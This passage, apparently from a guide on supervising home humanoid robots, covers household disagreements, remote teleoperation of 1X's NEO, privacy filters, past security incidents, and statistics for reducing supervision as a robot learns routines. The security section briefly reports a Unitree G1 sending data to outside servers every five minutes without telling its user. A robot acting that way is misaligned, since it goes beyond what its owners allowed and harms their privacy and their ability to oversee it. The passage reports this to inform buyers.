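| Fetching medicine after surgery | Serious or grave | Until the patient takes it | The patient | Yes, if awake and able to read the label | Approval before handing it over |

An owner who is away can let the robot **water the plants** alone and send a photo of each pot. If the photo shows dry soil, the robot can water that plant the next day. But overwatering may go unnoticed for weeks, so the owner should set a maximum amount. An owner who is at home needs no report. If a grandparent with a walking frame lives there, the main hazard is a puddle on the floor, so the robot should warn them about a spill immediately.

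For the **snack**, most participants in the survey wanted to drive the robot themselves, but this is less safe than it feels. A parent steering the arm from work sees the same camera picture as the robot's software and cannot see a trace of peanut butter on a knife. It is safer for the parent to pack a snack in a marked box in the morning and put it on its own shelf. In the afternoon, the robot sends a picture of the box and brings it to the child once the parent approves. The software should block all other food, because a hungry seven-year-old is likely to ask for it.

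**Medicine** needs to be checked when the robot hands it over. Suppose the robot makes three trips a day and picks the wrong bottle once in 200 trips, or about five times a year. A patient who reads every label and catches nine mistakes in ten would take the wrong medicine about once every two years, while a drowsy patient who catches half would take it nearly three times a year.

The patient must read the actual label, because a robot that has misread the bottle will announce the wrong name, and saying "yes" to that name adds no protection. If the patient is too drowsy or sees poorly, a carer can check a picture of the bottle, or a pharmacist can pack single doses so that the robot never has to choose a bottle. Single-dose packs also make a double dose less likely if the robot can reach only one at a time. The robot doesn't need approval to walk to the kitchen.

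### When people in the household disagree

Each procedure so far assumes one user, but the person who gives the robot its task may not be the one it affects. Some participants told Yang and colleagues that deciding to buy and use the robot would itself increase their sense of agency. A grandfather whose daughter bought the robot doesn't get that benefit. The board-game scenario likewise covers only the preferences of the absent son or daughter, not whether the mother wants to play against a robot.

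Yang and colleagues mention "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for a person's supposed benefit even though the person doesn't know the purpose or doesn't share it. Their survey did not test how households resolve such conflicts, so the following rules are based on argument rather than experiment.

People should normally make the decisions about their own body, room and belongings. If a carer schedules medicine for eight o'clock and the grandfather refuses it, the robot may offer it and explain what it is for. It must not press the cup into his hand, hide the pills in his food or stand in the doorway until he agrees. The carer may need to know that he refused, and the grandfather should know that the robot reports it.

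When someone can no longer understand a particular decision, a person responsible for them has to make it, but should take over only that decision. A man who can't manage his blood thinners may still be able to choose his lunch, so a carer's account in the app should let the carer overrule him about the medication but not about lunch.

A parent can set limits that a child cannot lift, such as keeping a food shelf locked. The child should still be able to stop the robot, send it away and choose between permitted snacks. Parents can allow more choices as the child grows. A teenager can reasonably decide when the robot tidies their room, since a delay usually leads to nothing worse than a messier room.

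Two adults with equal authority may also give conflicting orders, such as one asking the robot to clear the desk and the other wanting the papers left alone. The robot should tell both adults about the conflict and do whatever keeps both options open, which here means leaving the papers. Obeying the latest command would reward whoever speaks last. Waiting can also be risky. If the adults disagree about whether a child has already had her medicine, waiting and giving a second dose could both be harmful, so the robot should alert both parents at once and leave the decision to them.

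The owner decides which chores the robot does. Guests haven't agreed to live with it, so they should be able to refuse a drink from its hand, keep it out of the room where they sleep and stop it from touching their bags, without needing an account. They don't need to give it new chores or change its limits. A babysitter needs more control because she is responsible for the child while the parents are out. The parents can give her temporary authority to approve the snack box and restart the robot after a stop, and show her how to do both before they leave.

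## Supervision by remote operators

A household can also have a remote operator do a chore through the robot. 1X includes this service, called Expert Mode, with its NEO robot. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need remote operation, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

### From booking to training data

A session with NEO is meant to work like this:

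1. The owner adds a chore to a list in the app. If NEO doesn't know the chore, the owner books a 1X employee for a set time, as Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, explain.
2. At that time, the owner lets the operator in by voice or phone. The operator, who works in the United States, cannot connect without this step, smartmania.cz reports.
3. Light rings in place of the robot's ears change colour for as long as the operator is connected.
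4. Two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head send video from about an adult's eye height. The operator also hears what its microphones pick up.
5. The operator wears a Quest 3, a consumer virtual-reality headset, and guides the robot with two hand-held controllers.
6. A recording pairs the camera pictures with the operator's movements, which gives a neural network examples to learn from.
7. 1X uses such sessions to train Redwood, the AI model that runs NEO, so that the robot needs less help with a similar chore next time.

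The headset gives the operator almost no sense of touch. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* compares the work to pouring red wine with numb hands. An operator can see a glass but can't feel it slipping, so the robot's software has to control the grip.

1X also lets owners operate NEO themselves from anywhere, using the app and a VR headset. A daughter could fold her father's laundry this way, though she would have the same poor sense of touch as 1X's operators and much less practice.

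### What 1X promises and what others have tested

1X has promised several protections, and each leaves something for a buyer to ask:

| Protection | What 1X promises | What a buyer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator connects only when the owner allows it | Does the robot itself refuse other connections, or do staff merely follow a rule? |
| Light rings | The colour shows that an operator is connected | Can software switch the signal off while the cameras are running? |
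| Blurring | The operator sees people blurred | Does it cover the whole body, and does it happen before the video leaves the home? |
| No-go areas | The robot stays out of rooms the owner marks | Can the cameras still see in through an open door? |
| Monitoring | 1X monitors all its operators | Who checks the records, and can the owner see them? |

According to smartmania.cz, 1X will blur people, while Oitzman mentions only faces. If 1X blurs only faces, an operator could still see the body of someone who had just stepped out of the shower.

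Joanna Stern published the best-known independent test of the 1X Neo in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025. An operator controlled the robot during every task. Besides folding slowly and nearly falling at the dishwasher, the robot took five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's remark that it twisted its arm while trying to dance the Macarena.

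The test shows how well an operator could do chores with an early NEO, but not whether the blurring or the no-go areas work. It also suggests that a session may expose the home for a long time, because at two minutes per garment, a basket of 20 takes 40 minutes.

How often NEO will need an operator is unclear. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' writing, says NEO ships with 60–70% autonomy but gives no source. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Journal that NEO would do most things autonomously when it ships. Daring Fireball calls the product a scam and says it is unlikely ever to become autonomous enough to be practical. A competing robot from Figure failed 44% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, so a buyer may want to plan for frequent help.

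1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention operators, blurring or no-go areas, and they state that product descriptions on the website are not a warranty. The promised protections may be in the separate terms of sale, which the buyer accepts at the time of purchase, or in 1X's privacy policy. A buyer should check both documents before paying the balance.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that owners can always opt out of sharing data for training, and that the company doesn't sell the data or build a profile of the owner. But Børnich told the Journal that anyone who bought NEO in 2026 would be accepting a "social contract", because 1X cannot improve the robot without data from homes.

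Both statements can be true if owners may opt out of training but 1X counts on most of them not doing so. Opting out doesn't stop an operator from seeing the home during a session, because the operator has to see it to control the robot. Opting out also works best before the first session. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". A court can also order the company to hand over stored recordings.

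### Delay and lost connections

A remote operator sees the room with a delay, because the robot has to capture and compress the picture and the network has to carry it. The operator's command then takes time to travel back. Suppose each direction takes 0.15 seconds. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the robot moves 21 cm before the operator sees a danger, and another 21 cm while the command to stop is on its way. If the operator needs one second to react, the robot covers 1.8 metres before it starts to brake. It would cover 1.4 metres if someone in the room reacted just as quickly and pressed a stop button.

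Arms are a bigger problem. 1X lists a top hand speed of 8 m/s. At that speed the hand would travel 1.2 metres in 0.15 seconds, so the arm would finish a full swing before the operator saw it start.

Delay also slows chores. Sheridan and Ferrell's *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963) found that operators move a short way, stop, and wait to see the result. If a chore takes 200 such movements, a wait of 0.3 seconds after each adds a minute. A changing delay is harder to work with because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

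The robot therefore has to handle anything urgent by itself. The division that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes, between a fast layer for balance and a slower one for decisions, also works when a distant person makes the decisions. The table shows what a robot could do as the connection gets worse, with times that a manufacturer would have to adjust through testing:

| Connection | What the robot does by itself |
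|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps its balance, limits its speed and force, and stops for people, whatever the operator commands |
| Delay above 0.3 seconds | Slows down and warns the operator |
| No commands for half a second | Stops moving, stays balanced and keeps hold of its load |
| No connection for ten seconds | Tells people nearby, and puts the load down if it can do so safely without help |
| No connection for two minutes | Sits down in a clear spot and ends the session |
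| Connection restored | Waits for the operator to look at a live picture and confirm; if the session has ended, the owner must approve a new one |

The robot should also discard any command that arrives late. A command to close the hand may be safe when the operator sends it, but four seconds later a child's fingers may be in the way.

NEO has both Wi-Fi and 5G, so one could take over if the other fails. But a fault at the manufacturer's end would cut off the operator on both.

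### How many robots one operator can supervise

Assigning one operator to each robot is expensive. If an operator costs the manufacturer $25 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly subscription pays for about 20 hours, or 40 minutes a day, and leaves nothing for the robot. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to have one operator supervise several robots.

Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). The usual formula is:

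robots per operator = (time a robot works unaided ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other three keep working. After helping all four, the operator returns to the first, which has just finished its nine minutes alone.

Attention time includes the time the operator needs to understand an unfamiliar kitchen. If that adds a minute to each visit, the formula gives 9 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.25, so the operator can handle only three robots.

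Even with the original numbers, four robots work only if they ask for help in perfect rotation. In a home, a robot may drop a sock after one minute or after twenty. A standard queueing model, in which both times vary randomly around the same averages of nine and three minutes, gives these results:

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Share of time with at least one robot waiting | Average wait for help |
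|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | None |
| 2 | 47% | 12% | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 31% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 52% | 3 minutes 7 seconds |

With four robots, at least one is waiting about half the time. A three-minute wait doesn't matter much if the robot has dropped a sock, but it does if the robot is blocking a corridor that a grandparent needs to use.

The model also assumes that robots run into trouble independently. A faulty software update or a network failure could affect all four at once. If each robot then needs three minutes of the operator's time, the last one waits nine minutes. Such a delay is possible whatever the average is, so an operator who looks after several robots should deal only with problems that can wait.

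A buyer should ask whether the operator drives only one robot during a booked session, and what happens to the operator's other robots when one has an accident.

### Privacy filters and their cost

An operator needs to see enough to do the chore, but usually much less than the cameras show. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) surveyed people about their privacy concerns and then tested how well operators could do a task when a filter changed the picture. Respondents wanted protection from operators and preferred some filters to others. One filter balanced privacy and performance well for the task tested.

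That result shows that an operator doesn't always need the full picture. But it comes from a single task, and a filter that works for picking up objects may be useless for sorting laundry by colour. Each filter hides something different:

| Filter | What it hides | What remains visible | Cost to the chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | Facial features | Bodies, clothes and what people are doing | The operator misses a grimace or a worried look |
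| Blurred people | Most of a person's appearance | Where someone is | The exact position of a child's hand is harder to judge |
| Blurred text | Letters, prescriptions and screens | That there is post on the table | The operator can't sort post or read a washing label |
| Outlines only | Colours, photographs and most text | The shapes of people and furniture | Stains disappear, and dark and light clothes look alike |
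| No-go room | Everything behind a closed door | Nothing | The room stays dirty |

smartmania.cz makes a similar point about NEO, noting that a blurred face does not hide the letters on the table, and that the robot will not clean a bathroom it may not enter.

*Evaluation of Physical Marker Interfaces for Protecting Visual Privacy from Mobile Robots* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways to choose what a filter should hide. Participants chose objects in an office that a cleaning robot should blur, by clicking on a screen, sticking markers on the objects or pointing a wand at them. The screen was quicker and easier to use, but the markers helped people remember what they had chosen. A household may want both, so that someone could set up permanent no-go areas in the app and put a marker on a folder of bank statements before a session.

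Automatic blurring also makes mistakes. NEO's cameras can take 90 pictures a second, or 324,000 an hour. If someone stays in view for an hour and the software detects them in 99.9% of the pictures, it misses them in 324. One clear picture may be enough to embarrass them. The software can reduce the risk by continuing to blur an area for a few seconds after it loses track of a person, but this hides more of the room from the operator.

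Filtering the picture leaves the sound unchanged. Muting the microphones would protect conversations, but then the operator couldn't hear somebody shout "stop". The robot could instead recognise a few such words itself, stop at once and alert the operator without sending the rest of the conversation.

### Leaks and intrusions

Smaller home robots have already exposed people's private lives. *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (2022), by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, described 15 images that had reached private social media groups. Development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took the images in 2020. iRobot sent them to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and contract workers then shared them online. iRobot said that its testers had agreed to the recording.

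The pictures reached Facebook without anyone breaking into a robot. The people in them had agreed only to help improve a product. Each company or contractor that handles a recording adds another place where it can leak. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by deleting recordings it doesn't need, removing people from the rest before labeling begins, and keeping the work in-house. 1X's customers should ask whether outside contractors will see their recordings.

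In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. That October, Australia's ABC News reported that the intruders had used one in Minnesota to shout racist insults at a family, and could also steer it and see through its camera. ABC reporters worked with a security researcher to watch live video from another Ecovacs vacuum, with its owner's permission, and the robot gave no warning that anyone was watching.

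*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) links to a Fortune article about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums.

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in humanoids. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that could let an attacker take full control of one robot and spread the attack to others. Another group, led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, reported that a G1 sent data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. Neither group reported attacks on homes, and their findings concern Unitree's robots, not NEO.

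Unauthorised control of a humanoid could do far more harm than control of a vacuum. The intruder would have hands that could open a drawer or unlock a door, and a body heavy enough to hurt someone. Several measures limit the damage:

- The robot accepts an operator only after someone in the home has approved the session on the robot itself. An approval that exists only on the company's servers is not enough.
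- The limits on speed, force and distance from people apply to operators as well, and nobody can change them over the network.
- The signal that the cameras are on is part of their electrical circuit, so software can't turn it off separately.
- A cover for the cameras and a switch for the microphones work without the app.
- Operators get access to one robot for one session, and the owner can see a record of every connection.
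- The manufacturer pays outside experts to test the security, fixes faults quickly, and states how many years it will provide updates.

Each robot should come with its own passwords and keys, so that access to one does not give access to the others. An owner who suspects an intrusion should first get people out of the robot's reach, then use the normal stop if it works and disconnect the robot from the network.

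### When an operator is worth it

The best argument for remote operators is that they make a robot useful before it can work reliably alone. Crowe (2025) suggests in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* that 1X should present NEO as a way for people to work remotely, including in hotels and homes for older people. A trained operator can tell a child's drawing from waste paper or notice that a jumper shouldn't go in the dryer. But good judgement does not make up for poor control. The operator in the Journal's test knew how to load a dishwasher but still took five minutes to load a few dishes.

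Børnich argues that the arrangement is safer than hiring a cleaner, because 1X monitors its operators. Monitoring may deter an operator from looking through private papers. However, a cleaner normally records nothing, and the resident can see who the cleaner is and watch them work. With a remote operator, the resident doesn't know who else is in the room with the operator, and the cameras stay in the home after the session.

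Some people will accept supervision by remote operators. Crowe reports that Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at The Bot Company, argues that customers got used to similar concerns about Airbnb and Uber. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their home. Of the 870 who answered, 340 said it sounded awful and a breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let the robot train there. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 73 had always dreamed of one. Readers who chose to answer are not a representative sample, and what people say in a poll may differ from what they do.

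The owner also can't agree on behalf of everyone else. Guests may not know what a change of colour in the robot's ear rings means, and the owner's approval in an app doesn't notify them. The robot should announce aloud that an operator is connecting, and anyone in the room should be able to end the session. Residents also lose some of their sense of agency when a stranger takes control, particularly if they don't trust the company.

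A remote operator fits best when the chore is harmless, the household has chosen the time, and the people at home have agreed to it. Folding laundry in a tidied living room is a good example. Operators are a poor fit for helping someone wash, because the task involves the most private pictures and the closest physical contact, and a delayed command can hurt the person. A family also shouldn't count on an operator to look after a toddler or respond to a fall. In the flat with the toddler and the grandparent, the parents could book an operator to do the laundry while the child is out. The grandparent should have a say in the time and be able to send the operator away.

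## Reducing supervision as the robot learns a routine

A routine is a household task, such as laying the table for dinner, that the robot repeats in a way it has learned from the people or the home. Supervision should decrease as the robot improves, because the family saves no time if somebody has to watch the robot lay the table every evening. How far supervision can decrease depends on what the robot has learned, and people can't tell that from a few evenings when it lays the table correctly.

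### How a robot learns a routine

People can demonstrate a routine by steering the robot or guiding its arm. In an older project, Toyota Research Institute taught a research robot in real homes from a single demonstration. The teacher saw the room in 3D through the robot's sensors, selected behaviours and marked up the scene, for example by drawing the line around which a cupboard door turns. The robot then completed fairly complex tasks about 85% of the time, but it could not transfer a task to a different situation.

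A demonstration shows a robot one way that worked, but not why it worked. If a father pushes a chair aside before he puts down the plates, the robot can't tell from one lesson whether moving the chair is part of the routine. A mistake during the lesson can also cause errors later. In *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots* (2024), a home robot mistook a fork for a spoon while it was learning what belongs in the kitchen, and that mistake caused all its errors in recognising the kitchen and other places.

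People can teach a robot by correcting it while it practises. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes three ways to do this: an expert says what the robot should have done in the situations it reached, the robot asks for help when a situation is new or risky, or a person takes over when the robot struggles. Corrections cover situations that a good demonstration never includes, such as a plate hanging half off the edge of the table.

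People's corrections are less reliable than they seem. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and the task. Families without such experience would probably do no better. The robot also has to guess what a correction means. A mother who moves its arm to the left may want the glass on the left, or she may just be keeping the arm away from a candle.

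Stated preferences, such as "glasses on the right", make the purpose clearer but rarely cover the exceptions. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) helped ten families plan reminders that a robot would give them. The families described when, where and to whom each reminder applied, and what had to be happening at the time. Some also had to decide how long a situation should last before the robot spoke, and how often it could repeat itself. Instructions for laying a table need at least as many conditions as these reminders.

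Finally, the robot can infer a routine from what the household usually does. Nobody has to teach it, but it may learn habits that the household doesn't want it to continue, such as leaving dirty pans in the sink overnight.

### Purpose or motions

When all four members of a family are home for dinner, a robot that has learned only the motions of laying the table for four looks the same as one that works out who is coming. When one child is staying with a friend, the first robot will still put out four plates.

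In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) compared methods that copy a person's habits with one that models the person's goals. They simulated three households over several weeks, with a language model playing the resident. The resident could accept an object where the robot had put it, return it, or move it to where it was needed.

Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, predict which object the resident will move next and move it first. On recordings of residents living without a robot, both scored above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means no wrong moves and no missed ones. When the resident could react to the robot, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. STREAK added about 160 moves for every 100 that the resident would have made alone, because the resident kept putting things back. Retraining it only on moves that the resident had accepted made it worse, so a household has reason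 to keep the record of failed runs.

Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, groups movements into goals such as making breakfast and estimates which goal the resident is pursuing. It saved the resident about 18 of every 100 moves, but left things in the wrong place for another 12. A robot that knew the resident's next moves in advance would have saved 44. This is good evidence for modelling goals, but GAP also learned from rejected moves, which may explain some of the savings. Nobody has tested it with real families, who may react differently from the language model used in the tests.

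A robot can also miss the purpose because it doesn't perceive the detail that matters, such as whether the dishes in the dishwasher are clean. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If its software doesn't distinguish push doors from pull doors, a person who correctly approves only push doors will seem to answer at random. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) uses people's feedback to find such missing details.

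A household can test what the robot has learned by making one change that should matter and one that shouldn't. *GLOVE* (2026) describes such a test with a small robot that had to find a blue block. Moving the block slightly made no difference. But after the researchers swapped the blue block with a green one, a robot that relied on its memory would go to the old place and find the green block. If the robot sets the table for dinner, a parent could move the plates to another shelf, and the robot should still find them. On another evening, the parent could say that one person is away, and the robot should put out one fewer plate.

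### Five stages of supervision

The household has already chosen how much control to keep over each decision in a task, and the stages below show how experience can change that choice. The speed and force limits and the protective stops stay in place at every stage, because people react too slowly to replace them.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed to move on | What moves the routine back |
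|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person drives | Steer the robot or guide its arm | Several lessons with ordinary variations; the robot correctly states the goal and when not to start | If the lessons go badly, the household drops the task |
| 2. Robot acts while watched | Stay in sight, with a way to stop it | 30 clean runs, including some planned changes | A correction restarts the count; after an injury or a fall, nobody runs the routine until the manufacturer has explained and fixed the cause |
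| 3. Robot asks before acting | Answer a question and look at the result | 100 clean runs in total if a mistake would be minor, 300 if it would be serious but reversible; if it could be grave, the routine stays here | A wrong proposal, or acting without a yes |
| 4. Robot reports afterwards | Compare the report with the result | 300 clean runs in total if a mistake would be minor; otherwise the routine stays here | A false or missing report |
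| 5. Occasional checks | Inspect about one run in ten, chosen at random | None, as this is the last stage | A failed check, or a change in the home, the people or the software |

These numbers are proposals based on the calculation in the next part, not requirements from a standard. Clean runs carry over from one stage to the next as long as the robot and the routine stay the same.

In Basich and colleagues' system, a robot first needs approval for every action and later acts alone while a person stands ready to intervene. The table's order, with watching before asking, suits a home better because the person approving may be in another room, where they can judge the robot's plan but not its grip. It makes sense to watch the robot until its movements are dependable and then only require it to ask before acting. If a mistake could do serious harm even during practice, the robot should also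 ask while somebody watches.

A robot cannot safely interrupt some actions to ask a question. In a simulation by Basich and colleagues, a car overtaking an obstacle could ask before it entered the oncoming lane, but once there it could not safely stop and wait for an answer. Similarly, a robot that has to carry a full pan to the sink should ask before it lifts the pan.

An adult should decide when to reduce supervision of a routine, although the robot may suggest it. Basich and colleagues require the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a new level of autonomy. The return to closer supervision should be automatic, because a busy parent may put it off.

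A simulated delivery robot navigating doors and crossings on a campus asked for approval for 46% of its actions in the first trial. After 150 trials, it did 88% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. By then it had received about 275 approvals, refusals and overrides. The simulated person answered consistently, but the corrections in *Q-OIL* suggest that real people are less dependable teachers.

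Later work has tested this kind of learning on real robots. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robots detect their own failures and share control with a person, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, Sirius. The trend in interventions indicates how much work the robot still causes, but it is weak evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with self-driving cars, recommends using trends in human takeovers for planning but not for judging safety. In a home, interventions may also fall because people have stopped paying attention.

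### How many clean runs are enough

A run is clean if the robot achieves the right result and nobody has to correct it. If a watching parent catches a plate the robot drops, the run counts as a failure, because at a later stage nobody would be there to catch it.

Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* on each run. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication. The approximation works well for more than 30 runs.

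| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed for a daily chore |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 month |
| 100 | 3% | Just over 3 months |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | More than 8 years |

The robot may be much better than the bound, but the household can't know that from its own runs. The robot may also be worse than it looks after a good month. A robot that fails on average once in 20 runs still has a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

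One failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. After 300 runs with one failure, the rate could be as high as 1.6%, and the household needs about 473 runs in total to bring the bound back to 1%. At one run a day, that takes more than 15 months instead of ten. With two failures, the household needs about 630 runs.

If the manufacturer fixes the cause of a failure, the count for the affected step restarts at zero, because the earlier runs came from a different version of the robot. If nothing has changed, the failure has to stay in the count, because a household that restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 30 clean runs even from a poor robot.

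The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Thirty mornings with the same cup in the same place are close to one test repeated 30 times. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. Planned changes, such as moving the cup, make the runs more informative.

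Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatment, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before accepting that there were none. If a family notices only half of the robot's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 runs with no noticed failures are consistent with a rate of up to 2%.

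A claim such as "99% reliable" means little unless the household knows what the company counted. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these may be harmless, such as a grip that needs a second try. But errors add up within a task. Toyota's tasks had about 45 steps each, so even with a success rate of 99.6% per step, roughly one task in seven failed. The household should therefore count finished routines instead of movements.

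### Evidence from other homes

A manufacturer with 1,000 robots doing the same daily routine collects more runs in one morning than a family does in two and a half years. Those runs are useful to the family only if the other robots have the same hardware and software and the manufacturer includes every failure, not just the results from its best homes. The family also needs good reason to think that its home is no harder for the robot than the others.

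*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting counts as evidence of its safety in another. In its example, a car has driven through a city in winter without failures and is now being assessed for summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter runs replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 failure-free summer runs, adding the winter runs raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90% that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Further winter runs add little.

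Outside evidence would be weighted differently for a kitchen, but the method shows why it should count only in part. A flat with a toddler and a dog is harder than most, so runs in quiet homes without children provide little evidence about collisions there. They are more informative about whether the robot can grip a standard cup. Only runs in the family's own home can show whether the robot can identify whose cup it is.

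### Four days with eight families

Xu and colleagues tested the families' reminder plans in eight of the ten homes, for about four days each, using Temi, a mobile robot with a screen. At the planned time, the robot drove to a set place and took a picture. If it detected people, it could send the picture to a cloud AI model to check whether, for example, two children were doing their homework together. The robot then spoke the reminder if it applied.

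The robot gave 77 reminders, between 2 and 25 per family. Pictures triggered 49 of them, and family members called up the other 28 on the screen. Parents liked handing over the job of reminding, and several families found that children accepted reminders more readily from the robot.

The eight families had described their routines in detail, but five departed from their normal schedule within the four days. One daughter fell ill, which changed her mornings, her bedtime and her violin practice. Another family spent several evenings eating on the patio, where the robot had trouble reminding them to put away their phones. One boy took his iPad upstairs, possibly to avoid reminders about screen time.

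The robot also made mistakes with people and places. It gave a mother's reminder to her daughter, and it told a boy to limit his screen time while he was reading a book. The families mostly took this with good humour. In four homes the robot failed to dock at its charger, and its battery ran out without anyone noticing. The household should therefore treat a missing report as a failure rather than assume there was nothing to report.

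The study was too short to show how quickly supervision can decrease, and some families said they couldn't judge the robot's effect on their routines in that time. Even if a daily routine had worked perfectly for all four days, the failure rate could still have been as high as 53% (the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few runs). The families were also mostly white and had above-average incomes. Still, ordinary family life disrupted the robot within days, even though it only had to talk. A robot that handles objects will face the same disruptions, with worse consequences.

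### Why past success expires

A clean record shows how the robot performed with the home, people and software as they were at the time. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "virtual drift", the robot encounters something new, but the right action in familiar situations stays the same. In "real drift", a familiar situation calls for a different action. A robot's sensors can detect that the sofa has moved, but somebody has to tell the robot that unloading the dishwasher at three o'clock has become a bad idea because the new baby sleeps then.

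| Change | What may no longer be true | What the household should do |
|---|---|---|
| Moved furniture | Remembered positions and clear paths | Let the robot map the room again, then watch several runs |
| New baby | Who is within reach, which hours are quiet, what may lie on the floor | Repeat the risk assessment, then return every routine near the baby to the watched stage |
| Illness that changes habits | Times and places, and what the person can carry or check | Return to asking before each run, with somebody else answering if necessary |
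| Software update | Possibly anything the robot has learned | Read what changed, then return to watching any routine in which a mistake could be serious |

The robot's memories should also expire. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that the robot's software record when it saw an object and keep past events separate from the present state. A robot that grasped a cup a minute ago may no longer be holding it, and a walking frame that stood by the bed last night may now be in the hall.

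Software updates are the hardest case, because retraining a neural network to fold laundry better may also change how it handles a medicine bottle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of changes to the system itself for future work. Earlier methods for self-driving cars can carry evidence over from the old version to a new one, but only if there are grounds for believing that the new one is at least as safe.

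Frequent updates can also make the stages impossible to complete. If the manufacturer updates the robot every month and each update requires 30 watched runs, a daily routine never leaves the watched stage. A robot that keeps learning has the same problem. Patel and Chernova retrained GAP every five days, which would allow only five runs of a daily routine per version. For routines where mistakes are serious, the manufacturer should freeze the learned behaviour, update it rarely, and test each new version in its own trial homes first.

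### Medicine at eight each morning

For example, a grandmother who lives with her daughter might take one tablet at eight each morning. The pharmacist packs each dose separately and prints the patient's name, the drug and the date on the pack. A wrong tablet could do serious harm, so the robot always asks about the choice of pack, however well it has learned the routine.

In the first week, the daughter controls the robot as it goes to the drawer, takes the day's pack, and brings the pack and a glass of water to the table. She repeats the lesson with the packs in a different order. She also tells the robot to bring only the pack with today's date, only to her mother, once a day between 7:45 and 8:30. If no pack has today's date, or her mother has already taken the tablet, the robot must not start.

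Next, the daughter watches the robot until it completes 30 clean runs. Using only mornings would take a month, so she adds afternoon practice runs with empty packs. On the ninth run, she puts tomorrow's pack at the front of the drawer, and the robot takes it. It had learned to take the front pack, which happened to be the right one for the first eight runs. She corrects the rule, restarts the count and shuffles the packs before every run. The practice runs test whether the robot reads the date, but not how it copes with a sleepy patient in dim light, so the 30 clean runs should include real mornings.

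After that, the daughter no longer needs to stand by. The robot brings the pack and holds on to it until the grandmother has read the label and said yes. It then sends the daughter a report with a picture. The robot also has to recognise the right person. When Temi gave a mother's reminder to her daughter, it only caused some confusion, but medicine given to the wrong person could harm them.

The label check would still be necessary after ten months of runs without an error, because the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean three or four wrong packs a year.

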